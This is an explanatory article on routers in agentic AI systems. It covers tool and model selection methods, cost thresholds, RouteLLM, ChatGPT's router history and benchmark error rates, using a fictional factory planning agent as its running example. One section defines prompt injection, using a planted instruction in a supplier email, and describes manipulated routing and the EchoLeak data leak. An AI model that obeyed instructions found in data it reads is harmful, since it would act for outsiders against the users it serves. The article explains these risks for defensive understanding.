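# Routers in agentic AI systems: wrong selections, overproduction and security exposure

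## What is a router in an agentic system?

In an agentic AI system, a router is the component that assigns a request, or one step of a task, to a tool, a model or a sub-agent (an agent that works under another agent). The option it picks is the route, and each route has its own data, permissions and safeguards. For example, a factory's planning assistant may have several forecasting models to choose from when it plans production. If the router picks one that does not fit the product, the factory may make more than it can sell. If the router sends an outsider's email to a component that can also place orders, the sender may gain some influence over those orders.

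### Agents, tools and catalogues

Here, an agent is a language model that works through a task in several steps and decides along the way which actions to take. According to Anthropic's *Building effective agents*, some of the company's customers use the word only for fully autonomous systems, while others also apply it to systems that follow a more prescribed path. Willison's *Building effective agents*, a short commentary on that post, highlights its distinction between workflows, in which programmers set the order of the language-model calls in advance, and agents, in which the model directs its own process and tool use. Routers are used in both workflows and agents.

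Security agencies emphasize agents' ability to act. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) contrasts generative AI, which makes text, images and audio for people to use, with agents that plan and act without a person stepping in. The US agency CISA (2026) released the same guidance jointly with the Australian centre and other partners in May 2026.

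An agent acts through tools, which are functions outside the language model, such as a search, a database query or an order form. The model cannot run these functions itself, so it writes a structured request that names the tool and fills in the parameters. The surrounding software executes the request and adds the result to the model's context, the text the model uses to decide its next steps.

The router needs a catalogue, which is a list of the available tools or models with the descriptions the router reads. Many systems now use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way to describe and call tools. Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* presented it as a replacement for building a custom connection to each new data source, and Anthropic's *What is Model Context Protocol?* compares it to USB-C.

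Under MCP, a program that offers tools is a server, and the application on the agent's side is a client. The current specification, Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), sets out the exchange:

1. The client asks the server for its list of tools.
2. The server returns an entry for each tool, with a name, a description in ordinary language and a schema of the inputs the tool expects.
3. The language model selects a tool.
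4. The client sends the call, with the tool's name and the arguments, and passes the result back to the model.

The protocol defines the format of every message in this exchange but has no rule for the selection in step 3. It describes this arrangement as "model-controlled", meaning that the language model finds and calls tools based on its own interpretation of the context. So in a plain MCP system, the agent's language model is also the router. Other systems put a separate router in front of the model, which can be anything from a few keyword rules to a trained classifier.

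Some details of the specification affect how tool selection can go wrong. The catalogue may change over time, and it may vary with the caller's authorization so that it lists only the tools the client has permission to use. Tool names should be unique within one server, but two servers may each offer a tool called "search", and the specification leaves the client to tell them apart. It recommends, but does not require, that a person always be able to refuse a tool call.

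### What the router chooses among

A router may choose a tool, as in the exchange above, or a language model, in which case it is called a model router. The *AgentOpt v0.1 Technical Report* (2026) describes a model router's job as assigning each query to the most suitable model in a pool while balancing performance against cost and delay. *EvoRoute* (2026) points out that developers usually assign each role a fixed language model before the system runs, such as one for browsing the web and another for planning. It proposes a method that instead selects a model at every step.

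The choice matters more when the options are agents, because an agent goes on to make calls of its own. *Towards Generalized Routing* (2025) warns that one incorrect selection can cascade through a workflow and trigger further unsuitable calls. An agent can also be needlessly slow. *Learning Agent Routing From Early Experience* (2026) gives the example of a factual multiple-choice question that a language model answered correctly in 2.1 seconds, while an agent searched and reasoned for 123.9 seconds and reached the same answer. One example can't establish the average difference, but it shows why a system might use a router to choose between a model and an agent.

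Finally, the option may be a predictive model that returns a number, such as a demand model, which forecasts how many units customers will want. Research on routing deals mostly with tools, language models and agents, but the definition also covers demand models. A wrong selection can be harder to notice with a demand model, because an unsuitable one still returns a quantity that may look reasonable, whereas a language model given the wrong question will often produce a visibly irrelevant answer.

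A little notation covers all of these cases. Let q be a request and M the set of available options. The router is a function r that maps the request to one option:

r(q) = m, where m belongs to M.

Each option m brings four properties:

- a(m, q), its accuracy on this request;
- c(m, q), its price in money or time;
- D(m), the data that reaches it;
- P(m), its privilege, meaning what it may read, change or send.

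A model router in its usual form trades a against c. The other two properties come along with the choice whether or not the router takes them into account. Lotfi, Shanto and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Agentic AI*, make a related point about language models: the router's choice also settles which safety training stands behind the answer. (Theirs is a paper about open problems and reports no measurements.)

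The notation simplifies routing in two ways. First, some requests need several options at once. *Set-Valued Routing for Language-Model Agent Systems* (2026) therefore allows the router to return a set of agents, so it can err by selecting too few or too many. Second, a long task contains many routing decisions that are not independent. In experiments in the *AgentOpt v0.1 Technical Report*, the best language model for one role depended on which models filled the other roles, so a router that makes each choice well in isolation may still put together a poor combination.

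### A factory planning agent

The running example is a planning agent in a fictional factory that makes household appliances. As of October 2026, no documented incident had come to light in which an agent's router picked the wrong demand model and caused a real plant to overproduce. The agent has eight options.

| Option | Use | Data that reaches it, D(m) | What it can change or send |
|---|---|---|---|
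| Steady-sales model | Forecasts products that sell at an even rate | Recent sales | Nothing |
| Seasonal model | Forecasts products with a yearly pattern | Several years of sales | Nothing |
| Promotions model | Forecasts sales during discounts | Past sales, prices, campaign dates | Nothing |
| Email reader | Finds delivery dates and prices in suppliers' emails | Text that outsiders wrote | Nothing |
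| Web search | Looks up weather, news and prices | Public web pages | Sends search terms outside the company |
| Order tool | Places production orders | Product, quantity, date | Commits machines, material and staff |
| Cheap language model | Short, routine steps | The text of the step | Returns text to the agent |
| Strong language model | Planning and weighing of evidence | The text of the step | Returns text to the agent |

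Suppose a planner asks in mid-August how many desk fans the factory should make for September. The request involves several steps, so the router assigns it to the strong language model, which breaks it into a forecast, a check on supplies and an order. The router compares the request with the descriptions of the demand models and picks the seasonal one for the forecast, since people buy fans in summer. That model returns a quantity well below August's sales. A supplier has also emailed about a delivery of motors, so the router sends the message to the email reader and has the cheap language model summarize it. The router does not use the web search. The strong model then subtracts the fans already in the warehouse, checks the remainder against the motors on their way and proposes a quantity. The router selects the order tool, and the planner confirms the order before it goes out.

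The router made five choices here, and only the last affected anything outside the software. But the size of the order depended mostly on which demand model the router chose. The planner who confirms the order may see only a quantity, not which model produced it.

### Prompt injection, honest errors and manipulated ones

Prompt injection is text that a language model receives as data but follows as an instruction. For example, the supplier's email about the motors might end with a line asking any automated reader to write its summary in rhyme. If the planner then receives the delivery dates in rhyme, the language model has followed an email that the agent was only supposed to report on. The injection is indirect when the text arrives in a document, web page or tool result, as it does here, and direct when the user types it in.

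Lotfi and colleagues trace the weakness to the lack of a reliable way for an agent to separate data from instructions once both are in its context. They cite EchoLeak, a vulnerability with a 2025 catalogue number, in which a crafted email caused the office assistant Microsoft 365 Copilot to leak sensitive information without any action by the user.

Misrouting means choosing a route that is unfit for the request, by mistake or because someone manipulated the choice. A route is unfit if it is too inaccurate or too expensive for the job, exposes data that should have stayed elsewhere, or has more privilege than the step needs.

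In the September fans example, the router might pick the promotions model although the factory has no discount planned. This could be a mistake, perhaps because the planner mentioned last year's campaign in passing and the router gave the word "campaign" too much weight. A supplier who wants to sell more motors could also have caused it deliberately by writing about a campaign that doesn't exist. Either way, the factory gets the same inflated forecast.

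The cause still matters when estimating the risk. Accidental errors tend to occur when requests are vague or descriptions overlap, and a test on ordinary requests gives a fair idea of how common they are. That test doesn't predict how often the router will fail under attack, because an attacker looks for the inputs that make it fail. A router that errs on one ordinary request in a hundred may err on almost every request that an attacker has prepared.

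Manipulated routing and prompt injection overlap but are distinct. The supplier's imaginary campaign contains no instruction, only a false statement that the router takes into account. With the rhyming email, the route was correct, because an email reader is the right tool for an email, but the injection still worked. The two can also combine, when injected text instructs the agent which tool to use next.

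### Why routers have spread

Reporting on routers in 2026 is mostly about model routers and money. Goldman (2026), in *Why every company wants an AI model router right now*, describes companies that gave their programmers coding agents and then received bills they had not planned for, since an agent can work for hours and call an expensive language model repeatedly. In a survey she cites, 62% of organizations said an unexpected AI expense had materially altered a business decision in the past year. Companies told her that routing cuts the cost of running models by up to 30% in some cases. That figure deserves some caution because many people who quote such savings also sell routers. One of them, the head of the routing company Not Diamond, conceded that a small model used for the wrong task can also be expensive, because it may take longer to do the same work.

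Cost may not be the most durable reason to use a router. Mills (2026), in *Routing is coming for the frontier AI labs*, reports that average prices per token (the word fragment by which providers bill) have fallen steeply since mid-May, after the leading laboratories cut their prices. She also reports that some companies want to decide which providers see their data. According to Goldman's interviews, restrictions on access to Anthropic's Fable model led some customers to reconsider their dependence on a single supplier, and a router makes it easier to switch.

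Larger firms have entered the router market. The payments company Stripe confirmed on 19 August 2026 that it was buying OpenRouter, a gateway to several hundred language models. Mills puts the price at more than $8 billion, while The Indian Express' *Stripe to buy OpenRouter* cites a New York Times figure of over $7.5 billion and says that the companies have not disclosed the full terms. PYMNTS's *Stripe and Ramp Are Betting on AI Traffic Controllers* (2026) reports that Ramp, a company that manages corporate expenses, made an almost identical move in the same week.

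There is less independent reporting on tool routing. The maintainers of the Model Context Protocol (2026) report nearly half a billion monthly downloads of their main software kits. The count is their own, and downloads are only a loose guide to use, but it suggests that a great many developers are connecting language models to catalogues of tools.

InfoQ's *Cloudflare Adds Auto Router to AI Gateway* (2026) describes a model router from Cloudflare, which runs network infrastructure for websites. A classifier scores each request for complexity, ambiguity, stakes and dependence on context, and then picks a language model. On Cloudflare's own benchmark, the router's success rate was ten points below that of Claude Opus 5.5, one of the strongest models available, at a third of the cost. Practitioners have asked how reliable the stakes score remains over a long agent session. In the factory, for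 example, a request for a forecast looks harmless, but the order that commits the machines comes several steps later.

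## How does a router choose?

When a planner asks how many desk fans to make for September, the router has the text of the request, the catalogue and perhaps a record of earlier requests. It does not have a(m, q), the accuracy demand model m would reach on request q, because nobody can measure that until the model has run and September is over. So every routing method estimates a(m, q) from something easier to observe, such as a word in the request, the request's similarity to a stored text, or the models' results on other requests.

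*Model Routing and LLM Gateways*, AI Engineer's guide for practitioners, traces routing to a 1975 report in which John Rice formalized the choice of an algorithm from the features of a problem. Features leave information out, so a router may be unable to distinguish two requests that need different options.

The guide recommends that the system first remove every option that lacks a required function or has no permission to receive the data, then rank the rest by quality. In the factory, this rules out the web search for any step that contains confidential prices.

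### Fixed rules

A fixed rule is a condition that a programmer writes in advance, for example "if the request contains the word *discount*, use the promotions model". The router checks the condition and outputs one option, without estimating how likely it is to be right. Rules are fast and take little compute, and anyone can read them to see why the router made a choice.

A router can use signals other than a request's wording. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Workload–Router–Pool Architecture for LLM Inference Optimization*, point out that a request carrying a list of tool definitions almost certainly comes from an agent and not from a person chatting, and a router can use that fact without analyzing the text. Their own router combines thirteen types of signal, including keywords, the language of the request and its subject area.

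Rules can conflict when there are several signals. A question about September fans that mentions last summer's discount matches both the seasonal rule and the promotions rule, and someone has to decide which takes precedence. Rules also fail on cases their author didn't foresee. If a planner writes "clearance weekend" instead of "discount", the promotions rule isn't triggered.

### Similarity to stored text

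A router can get around differences in wording by comparing embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text, computed so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The router takes the embedding of the request, e(q), and the embedding of each tool's description, e(m), and calculates their cosine similarity:

s(q, m) = e(q) · e(m) / (‖e(q)‖ ‖e(m)‖)

The router then picks the option with the highest score or passes on a short list of the best few. The score measures how closely an option's description resembles the request, not how likely the option is to succeed. If the description of the seasonal model mentions summer products, the model will score well for a request about fans. If a statistician described the same model as "decomposition of periodic series", its score would probably be lower, although its forecasts would be identical.

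Past requests can make up for a poor description. Chen and colleagues report a method that shifts each tool's embedding toward the average of the requests it handled successfully. They tested it on MetaTool, a benchmark for tool selection, with a measure that rewards placing the right tools near the top of a list of five. The score rose from 0.869 to 0.940 out of 1. The router does this work in advance, so it adds no delay when a request arrives. But a new tool has no successful requests yet, so the router has to rely on its description alone.

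### Trained classifiers

A classifier learns from requests labelled with the option that did best on each. For each new request, it outputs a probability for every option. Many classifiers build on BERT, a small language model from 2018 that analyzes text but does not write it. Training lets the router use word combinations that nobody wrote a rule for.

The classifier has no information about options or kinds of request that were missing from its examples. If the factory buys a fourth demand model, someone has to collect new examples and train the classifier again. The labels also determine what the classifier predicts. If they record which of two answers people preferred, it predicts preference, and AI Engineer notes that the preferred answer is not necessarily the correct one.

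Companies can also buy routing as a service. Amazon's Bedrock platform, for example, has offered a router for pairs of language models since April 2025. AI Engineer reports that in Amazon's internal tests, the router added about 85 milliseconds of delay for nine requests out of ten. According to Amazon's documentation, the router is optimized for English and does not adapt to a customer's own results. A factory whose planners write in German would therefore have to test it on their requests before relying on it.

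### A language model that picks from the catalogue

When the agent's language model is also the router, as in a plain MCP system, it reads the request, the whole catalogue and the conversation so far, so it can use context that the other methods usually miss. For example, if the planner said ten messages ago that the company had cancelled the autumn discount, the language model can take this into account when it chooses a demand model.

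This flexibility makes language models slower and more expensive. Roitman (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models*, reports that a language model typically takes 0.5 to 5 seconds per decision, against 10 to 70 milliseconds for a specialized model, and costs up to 400 times as much. These figures vary widely with hardware and model size. Chen and colleagues also cite work in which a full catalogue could fill around 90% of the context window, and in which retrieving only the relevant tools and instructions cut the context per step by about 95%. This is one reason systems often use similarity to shortlist options and then let the language model choose among them.

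The router normally outputs a single choice without a probability. A developer can prompt the language model to state its confidence, but Roitman considers these statements notoriously unreliable. The language model also has to rely on each tool's description. If nobody updated the seasonal model's description after its data went out of date, the language model cannot detect this from the catalogue.

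### Small decision models

Roitman's guide is mainly about small models that return a decision directly instead of writing an answer word by word. He calls them "System 1" models, after the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's name for fast, intuitive thinking. They include BERT classifiers and rerankers. A reranker reads a request together with one candidate and scores the pair. It can score a new tool without retraining, as long as the tool has a description.

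For the fans request, such a model might return scores of 0.71 for the seasonal model, 0.20 for the steady-sales model and 0.09 for the promotions model. The system can use these scores to decide whether to proceed. For example, it could ask the planner whenever the highest score is below 0.8. This works only if the scores are calibrated, meaning that about 71% of choices with a score of 0.71 are right.

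Calibration is hard to maintain. Adding an irrelevant fourth option may change the relative scores of the first three, and Roitman's guide also covers bias from the order of the options. The scores compare only the listed options. If the factory has just launched a product with no sales history, the three demand models may all be unsuitable, but their scores will still add up to 1 unless the list includes an option such as "none of these".

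### The threshold rule

Many model routers choose between just two language models, a strong one and a cheap one. Ong, Almahairi and colleagues (2024), in *RouteLLM*, split this choice into two parts. The router first estimates the probability that the strong model will do better on request q, and then compares the estimate with a threshold α between 0 and 1:

- if P(strong does better | q) ≥ α, use the strong model;
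- if P(strong does better | q) < α, use the cheap model.

A higher α saves money because fewer requests go to the strong model. The right value depends on what a failure costs.

Let d be the extra price of the strong model, L the loss from one failure and f the chance that the cheap model fails on this request. Assume for now that the strong model always succeeds. Upgrading then costs d for certain and avoids an expected loss of f × L, so it pays when

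f > d / L.

If the strong model costs $0.03 more and a failure costs $0.50, upgrading pays once f exceeds 0.03 / 0.50, or 6%. The strong model always succeeds in this example, so it does better exactly when the cheap one fails, and α should be 0.06. If the strong model also fails on 2% of such requests, the cheap model's failure rate has to exceed 8% before upgrading pays, because the difference between the two rates must exceed 6 percentage points.

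The threshold falls quickly when failures have consequences outside the software. The factory amounts below are invented, and the extra price stays at $0.03.

| What a failure leads to | Loss from one failure | Upgrading pays when the cheap model's chance of failing exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| The planner asks again | $0.50 | 6% |
| The planner spends an hour correcting a plan | $40 | 0.075% |
| The factory makes 400 surplus fans and loses $15 on each | $6,000 | 0.0005% |

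The last threshold is one failure in 200,000. No factory has enough past requests to tell whether the cheap model fails that rarely, so it should use the strong model for every step that determines the size of an order. Not every wrong forecast ends in a surplus. If only one in twenty does, and the others cost nothing, the average loss is $300 and the threshold rises to one in 10,000, a failure rate still far too low for the router to estimate.

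Even a strong language model can make mistakes, and a human check may be worth more than upgrading to one. Suppose a planner spends $10 worth of time comparing the forecast with last year's sales. If the planner catches every error, the check pays for itself once the chance of a surplus run exceeds about one in 600.

L is often missing from the request, because a request for a forecast may be worded the same way whether or not an order follows. The surrounding system has to supply it, for example by marking every forecast that will feed into an order.

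The rule also assumes that one option is stronger in general. This is not true of demand models, since the promotions model may be the best choice during a discount and the worst one without it. With more than two options, or options that are good at different things, the router can instead choose the m that minimizes

c(m, q) + (1 − a(m, q)) × L,

where a(m, q) is now the chance that option m is right. Even this is a simplification for forecasts, which can be slightly or badly wrong, with a different loss in each case.

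### The four RouteLLM routers

RouteLLM used GPT-4 as the strong model and Mixtral 8x7B as the cheap one, both of which are now outdated. Its routers remain a useful reference because they apply four methods to the same problem. *How Robust Are Router-LLMs?* (2025) describes RouteLLM as the most prominent routing method based on preference data.

The data came from Chatbot Arena, a website where people enter a prompt, see answers from two anonymous language models and vote for the better one. Ong and colleagues started with about 80,000 votes. On average, each pair of models was compared in fewer than 0.1% of them, so the researchers sorted the models into ten tiers and treated the top two tiers as strong and the third as weak. They kept the queries and the winners but removed the answers, because a router has to choose a model before any answer is written.

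Each of the four routers estimates the probability that the strong model wins:

- Similarity-weighted ranking compares the embedding of a new query with every query in the training data. A past query with a similarity score of 1 gets ten times the weight of one with a score of 0. The router then fits a Bradley–Terry model, which gives each side a strength and converts the difference into a probability of winning. It repeats this calculation for each new query.
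- Matrix factorization comes from recommendation systems. It represents every language model and every query as a list of numbers and learns a function δ(M, q) for the quality of model M's answer to query q. The probability is σ(δ(strong, q) − δ(weak, q)), where σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1.
- The BERT classifier converts the query into a list of numbers, and a logistic regression turns that list into a probability.
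- The LLM scorer is a version of Llama 3 8B, a small language model, that Ong and colleagues trained to predict the result of the comparison as its next token. The router reads the win probability from the probabilities of the possible results.

*Rerouting LLM Routers* (Shafran, Schuster and colleagues, 2025) describes the LLM scorer differently, as a model that rates a query's difficulty from 1 to 5. Under either description, the router compares one number with a threshold.

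Even the most expensive of these routers to run, similarity-weighted ranking, added no more than 0.4% to the cost of an answer from GPT-4.

| Router | Requests per second | Cost per million requests |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity-weighted ranking | 2.9 | $39.26 |
| Matrix factorization | 155 | $3.32 |
| BERT classifier | 70 | $3.19 |
| LLM scorer | 42 | $5.23 |

Ong and colleagues measured what share of queries each router had to send to GPT-4 to close half of the quality gap between the two language models. On MT Bench, a set of 160 open-ended questions, a random router needed to send 49%. The matrix factorization router needed to send 25% when trained on the Chatbot Arena votes alone, and 13% after the researchers added about 120,000 comparisons judged by GPT-4, which cost around $700.

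Their largest reported saving, a factor of 3.66, comes from this result. But that figure compares the router with a random router that reaches the same quality, not with sending every query to GPT-4. On MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions, the factor was only 1.41.

The routers depended heavily on their training data. When trained on chat votes alone, all four did about as well as a random router on MMLU and on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Adding about 1,500 MMLU questions, less than 2% of the training data, clearly improved every router's performance on MMLU. Replacing the language models did much less harm. Without retraining, the routers still worked well on MT Bench when choosing between two Claude 3 models or two Llama 3.1 models. This suggests that training the factory's router on examples of its planners' own requests may matter more than retraining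 it each time a supplier releases a new language model.

### When a threshold meets new requests

Even a trained router needs a threshold, and a threshold that works for one kind of request may fail for another. For their experiments on attacks, Shafran and colleagues wanted the RouteLLM routers to send about half of all queries to the strong model. But with a threshold set on Chatbot Arena queries, the routers sent it about 98% of the exam-style questions in MMLU and GSM8K.

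The threshold is a fixed score, so if a new kind of request tends to score higher, more requests end up above it even though nobody has changed the setting. To correct for this, Shafran and colleagues set separate thresholds for each exam-style benchmark, using 1,000 of its questions. The share sent to the strong model was then between 43% and 56%. On MT Bench, where they kept thresholds based on Chatbot Arena, the share ranged from 57% to 81%, depending on the router.

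This error raised costs but did not lower the quality of the answers. At an extra $0.03 per upgraded request, a company that expected to upgrade half of 1,000 requests would have budgeted $15 and paid $29.40. A shift in the other direction would be harder to notice, because the bill would fall while more of the difficult requests went to the cheap model.

Setting a threshold to meet a quota also differs from setting it by the cost of failure. A quota of half controls spending, but it ignores whether a failure costs 50 cents or $6,000. The rule f > d / L requires the scores to be calibrated probabilities, whereas a router can meet its quota exactly with uncalibrated scores.

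### Cascades and fallbacks

A cascade calls a cheap model first, checks its answer and calls a stronger model only if the answer fails the check. This gives it an advantage over an ordinary router, which has to choose before any model has answered.

AI Engineer describes an early example, *FrugalGPT* (2023), by Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou. In one experiment, their cascade used news headlines to determine which way the price of gold was moving. A small trained model scored each answer, and the cascade stopped when the score was high enough. At March 2023 prices, the cascade reached 87.2% accuracy for $6.50, while GPT-4 alone reached 85.7% for $33.10. A cascade can outperform its strongest model because the cheaper models are sometimes right where the strongest is wrong. But this task had few possible answers, which makes an answer easier to check than a production plan.

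A cascade incurs the cost of the first attempt and the check on every request. If the cheap model costs $0.002, the check $0.001 and the strong model $0.032, a cascade that rejects 30% of the first answers costs $0.0126 per request on average. If it rejects 95%, the average is $0.0334, more than using the strong model alone. Each rejection also makes the user wait for a second answer.

The check can also be wrong, accepting a bad answer or rejecting a good one. AI Engineer recommends checking the second answer too and returning no answer if both fail, because running out of attempts doesn't make the last answer acceptable.

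In the factory, a cascade would suit the summary of the supplier's email, because software can compare the delivery dates in the summary with those in the original. It is less useful for a forecast, because real demand is unknown until the season ends and the check can only test whether the quantity is plausible. It would not help with the order tool, since the agent can't place an order first and check afterwards whether it should have.

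A fallback is what the system does when the first route fails or the router is unsure. The right response depends on the reason for the failure. If a language model is overloaded, the system can wait or try another one. If a tool refuses access, the system should stop, since switching to a route with more privilege would defeat the purpose of the restriction. AI Engineer warns that error codes don't always show the reason for a failure. Anthropic's service, for example, uses code 429 both for a temporary limit and for an exhausted monthly allowance, and a short wait helps only with the temporary limit.

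Timeouts are especially risky for tools that take actions. Suppose the order tool receives an order for 2,000 fans but its confirmation never arrives. If the system automatically repeats the order, the factory may make 4,000. The fallback would then cause a surplus even though the forecast and the original route were correct.

When the router is unsure, it may fall back on a default option or query the planner. Querying prevents some mistakes but also interrupts the planner when the router would have been right.

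### Routing inside ChatGPT

The best-known router for language models appeared in ChatGPT on 7 August 2025. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), GPT-5 combined a fast model for most questions, a slower reasoning model for harder ones and a router that chose between them. The router based its choice on the type and complexity of the conversation, the need for tools and explicit requests such as "think hard about this". OpenAI trained it continuously on how often users switched models, which answers they preferred and whether answers were correct. When users reached their usage limits, smaller "mini" models handled their remaining questions.

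The router failed almost immediately. Willison (2025) reproduces a statement of 8 August in which Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that the "autoswitcher" had been out of service for part of the previous day and that GPT-5 had therefore "seemed way dumber". Axios' *OpenAI's big GPT-5 launch gets bumpy* (2025) gives the same explanation. Altman also promised changes to the decision boundary, the point at which the router switches from one model to the other, so OpenAI evidently thought the router needed adjustment even when it was working.

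*GPT-5's model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2025) covered the complaints within a week of the launch. OpenAI then let users choose between automatic, fast and thinking modes. The Decoder's *ChatGPT users can now toggle auto fast and thinking modes* reports that some users had found the automatic routing opaque and unreliable, and that some suspected OpenAI of using it to send expensive requests to cheaper models. The reports don't establish that this suspicion was correct, and users had little means of checking it because the router's choice was hard to see.

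OpenAI also used the router for safety. Its *Model Release Notes* for 3 October 2025 explain that it had been sending sensitive parts of conversations, such as those showing acute distress, to reasoning models. After updating its fast model, GPT-5 Instant, OpenAI began sending them to that model instead, because it judged the answers to be equally good and they arrived sooner. The requests were the same, but the best route changed because one of the models had improved.

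In December 2025, OpenAI removed automatic switching to reasoning models for users of its Free and Go plans and made GPT-5.2 Instant their default. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs* presents the change as a way to save money. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits* places more emphasis on people's expectation that faster answers are better. The two explanations are plausible and compatible.

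Automatic switching remained available to paying users but became less prominent in March 2026, when OpenAI moved it to a setting under "Configure", according to Devicebase's *Updates to the model picker in ChatGPT* (2026), which reposts the company's announcement. In the same month, OpenAI made GPT-5.4 mini the fallback for paying users who reached their limit on GPT-5.4 Thinking. This fallback depends on how much someone has already used the service, so a difficult question may go to a smaller model because it comes late in the week.

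By October 2026, a user's plan largely determined which model ChatGPT used. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* for 7 October assign GPT-6 Sol to chats on the Plus, Pro, Business and Enterprise plans and GPT-6 Luna to those on Free and Go, while the Pro reasoning option uses GPT-6 Astra. These rules are fixed and depend on the subscription and the user's settings. ChatGPT's voice mode still makes part of the decision during a conversation. Since September, it has been able to call GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra when it needs to search or work through a harder question, but the user chooses the model in advance.

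## How often do routers choose wrongly without an attacker, and why?

A router's error rate depends on the catalogue, the requests and the definition of a wrong choice. A strict measure for tool routers is complete recall, the share of tasks for which the router selected every tool needed. It ignores surplus tools, so a router that always passed on the whole catalogue would score a perfect 1. Researchers usually compare a model router's accuracy with that of an oracle, an imaginary router that picks a model that will answer correctly whenever one exists.

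### Rai's test of a tool router

*Beyond Plain MCP* (Rai, 2026) measured complete recall in a simulated company with 12 MCP servers and 42 mock tools for work such as billing, inventory and customer support. A task might be to total some invoices, or to look up a record and act only if it met a condition. A program then inspected the company's state, so an agent couldn't pass just by claiming to have finished.

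The agents were three open-weight language models, which anyone can download and run: Qwen3.8-27B, Gemma-4-26B-A4B and Nemotron-3-Nano. Rai pre-registered the main test, fixing the hypotheses and analysis in writing before running it. In this test, each agent attempted 119 tasks under each of five configurations, for a total of 1,785 runs.

The router worked in three steps:

1. An embedding search shortlisted the 30 tools that best matched the task.
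2. A small language model, which Rai had trained for this job, estimated for each candidate the probability that the task needed it, either directly or because its result fed another step.
3. The router passed on the tools that scored above a threshold of 0.05.

A threshold this low lets through tools that may not be needed. That makes sense when a missing tool can stop a task and an unneeded one mostly just uses extra tokens.

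The router selected an average of 2.6 tools per task. It missed a needed tool in three of the 119 tasks, for a complete recall of 0.975. If the tasks were independent, three misses would be consistent with a true miss rate of about 1% to 7%. The real uncertainty is greater, because Rai generated the tasks from only 21 templates. The router had also trained on tasks with a similar structure. In development tests, rewording the tasks lowered its complete recall from 1.000 to 0.964.

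In exploratory runs outside the pre-registered test, Rai also tested larger catalogues by adding real tools that no task needed. Complete recall dropped to 0.65 with 200 tools and 0.44 with 2,000, because the embedding search left needed tools off the shortlist and the second step couldn't select them. Training the small model made no difference here, since the untrained version reached the same limit.

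A likely reason is that the description of a tool needed for an intermediate step may have little in common with the wording of the request. In the factory, a question about September fans resembles the description of a demand model but not that of the email reader, although the plan depends on the motor deliveries in the supplier's email.

### What happens after a miss

A system with a good fallback can continue a task after a miss. Rai compared two fallbacks on ten tasks with 2,000 tools, using the Qwen agent in "code mode". In this mode, the agent writes a short script that calls the tools, and only the script's final output enters its context.

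With the first fallback, the agent could request more tools without limit. Each request added long tool descriptions to the context, and tasks took up to 23 calls and 900,000 tokens. With the second fallback, the agent first tried again in code mode with a search over the full catalogue. If that failed, it could request more tools at most twice.

| Arrangement with 2,000 tools | Tasks completed | Average time | Tokens per task |
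|---|---|---|---|
| Plain MCP, all tools in the context | 0 of 10 | Context too small | – |
| Router, unbounded fallback | 4 of 10 | 223 seconds | 370,000 |
| Router, bounded fallback | 9 of 10 | 16 seconds | 34,000 |
| Code mode without the router | 9 of 10 | 6 seconds | 14,000 |

The success rates are rough because they come from only ten tasks, but the difference in time is too large to dismiss. The bounded version changed both the search over the full catalogue and the limit on requests, so the comparison can't separate their effects. It does show that the success rate can be high despite low recall if the agent can recover.

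The last row raises the question of whether the router was useful at all. Rai's central hypothesis was that putting a router in front of code mode would improve on code mode alone, and the pre-registered test did not confirm it. The main measure was a utility score that subtracts tokens and time from success:

U = success − 0.01 × (tokens / 1,000) − 0.002 × seconds

In Rai's doubled sample of 238 tasks, the router changed this score by −0.028 for Qwen, +0.099 for Gemma and +0.109 for Nemotron. None of these differences was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The router may help weaker agents and slightly hinder strong ones, but the result is inconclusive because the protocol required about 300 tasks to settle smaller differences.

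Not every failure came from the router. Nemotron completed 67% of the original 119 tasks with the trained router and 68% when Rai gave it the exact list of tools each task needed, so better routing could hardly have helped this agent.

The study has a single author, who also built the simulated company, the router and the tasks. Its mock tools responded instantly, and the study used no real third-party servers. A factory could use Rai's method, but it would have to measure recall on its own catalogue.

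### How far model routers fall short

For model routers, let Y(m, q) be 1 if model m answers request q correctly and 0 if it doesn't. The router's accuracy is the average of Y(r(q), q) over all requests, where r(q) is the model the router picks for q. The oracle's accuracy is the average of the highest Y(m, q) of any model in the pool, so the oracle fails only when every model does.

*The Routing Plateau* (Lu, Zhang et al., 2026) compared 21 routing methods on five benchmarks. The best configurations were 10.6 to 29.4 percentage points less accurate than the oracle. The top five methods differed by only 0.22 points on average, although they worked in very different ways.

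Luck can inflate an oracle's score, because a weak model sometimes guesses correctly on a question it usually gets wrong. To test for this, Lu and colleagues sampled ten answers from each model to each question on one benchmark and counted a model as correct only if most of its answers were correct. About 93% of the gap remained, so luck explains little of it on that benchmark.

A more practical comparison is with sending every request to one good model. *LLMRouterBench* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that several recent routers, including OpenRouter's commercial one, did not reliably beat the best single model. That model was identified in hindsight, which gives it a small advantage that a real buyer would not have. *Embedding Geometry Shapes LLM Routing* (2026) found that, ignoring cost, none of the routers tested was more accurate than the best single model on data unlike the training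 data. A router may still save money, but these results are a reason to be skeptical of vendors who also promise better answers.

A router that wins a single run by one percentage point may lose the next, because models' answers can vary between runs. In *Most of the LLM Routing Gap Is Task Type* (Lee, 2026), 14 language models answered 294 questions twice with identical settings, including those meant to remove randomness, yet 5.37% of the results changed from correct to incorrect or the reverse.

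### Similar names

When two tools have similar names, the router must rely on smaller differences in their descriptions. *A Practical Guide for Designing, Developing, and Deploying Production-Grade Agentic AI Workflows* (Bandara, Gore and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that turned news into podcasts. In its last step, an agent had to submit the finished script to the code-hosting site GitHub through an MCP server with several tools. The agent's choice of tool was often ambiguous, and it filled in parameters inconsistently. Rewriting its instructions several times did not solve the problem. The developers then replaced the server with one function that did the whole job, and the step became reliable. This was one system without published error counts, and replacing the server removed other sources of failure besides the choice of tool.

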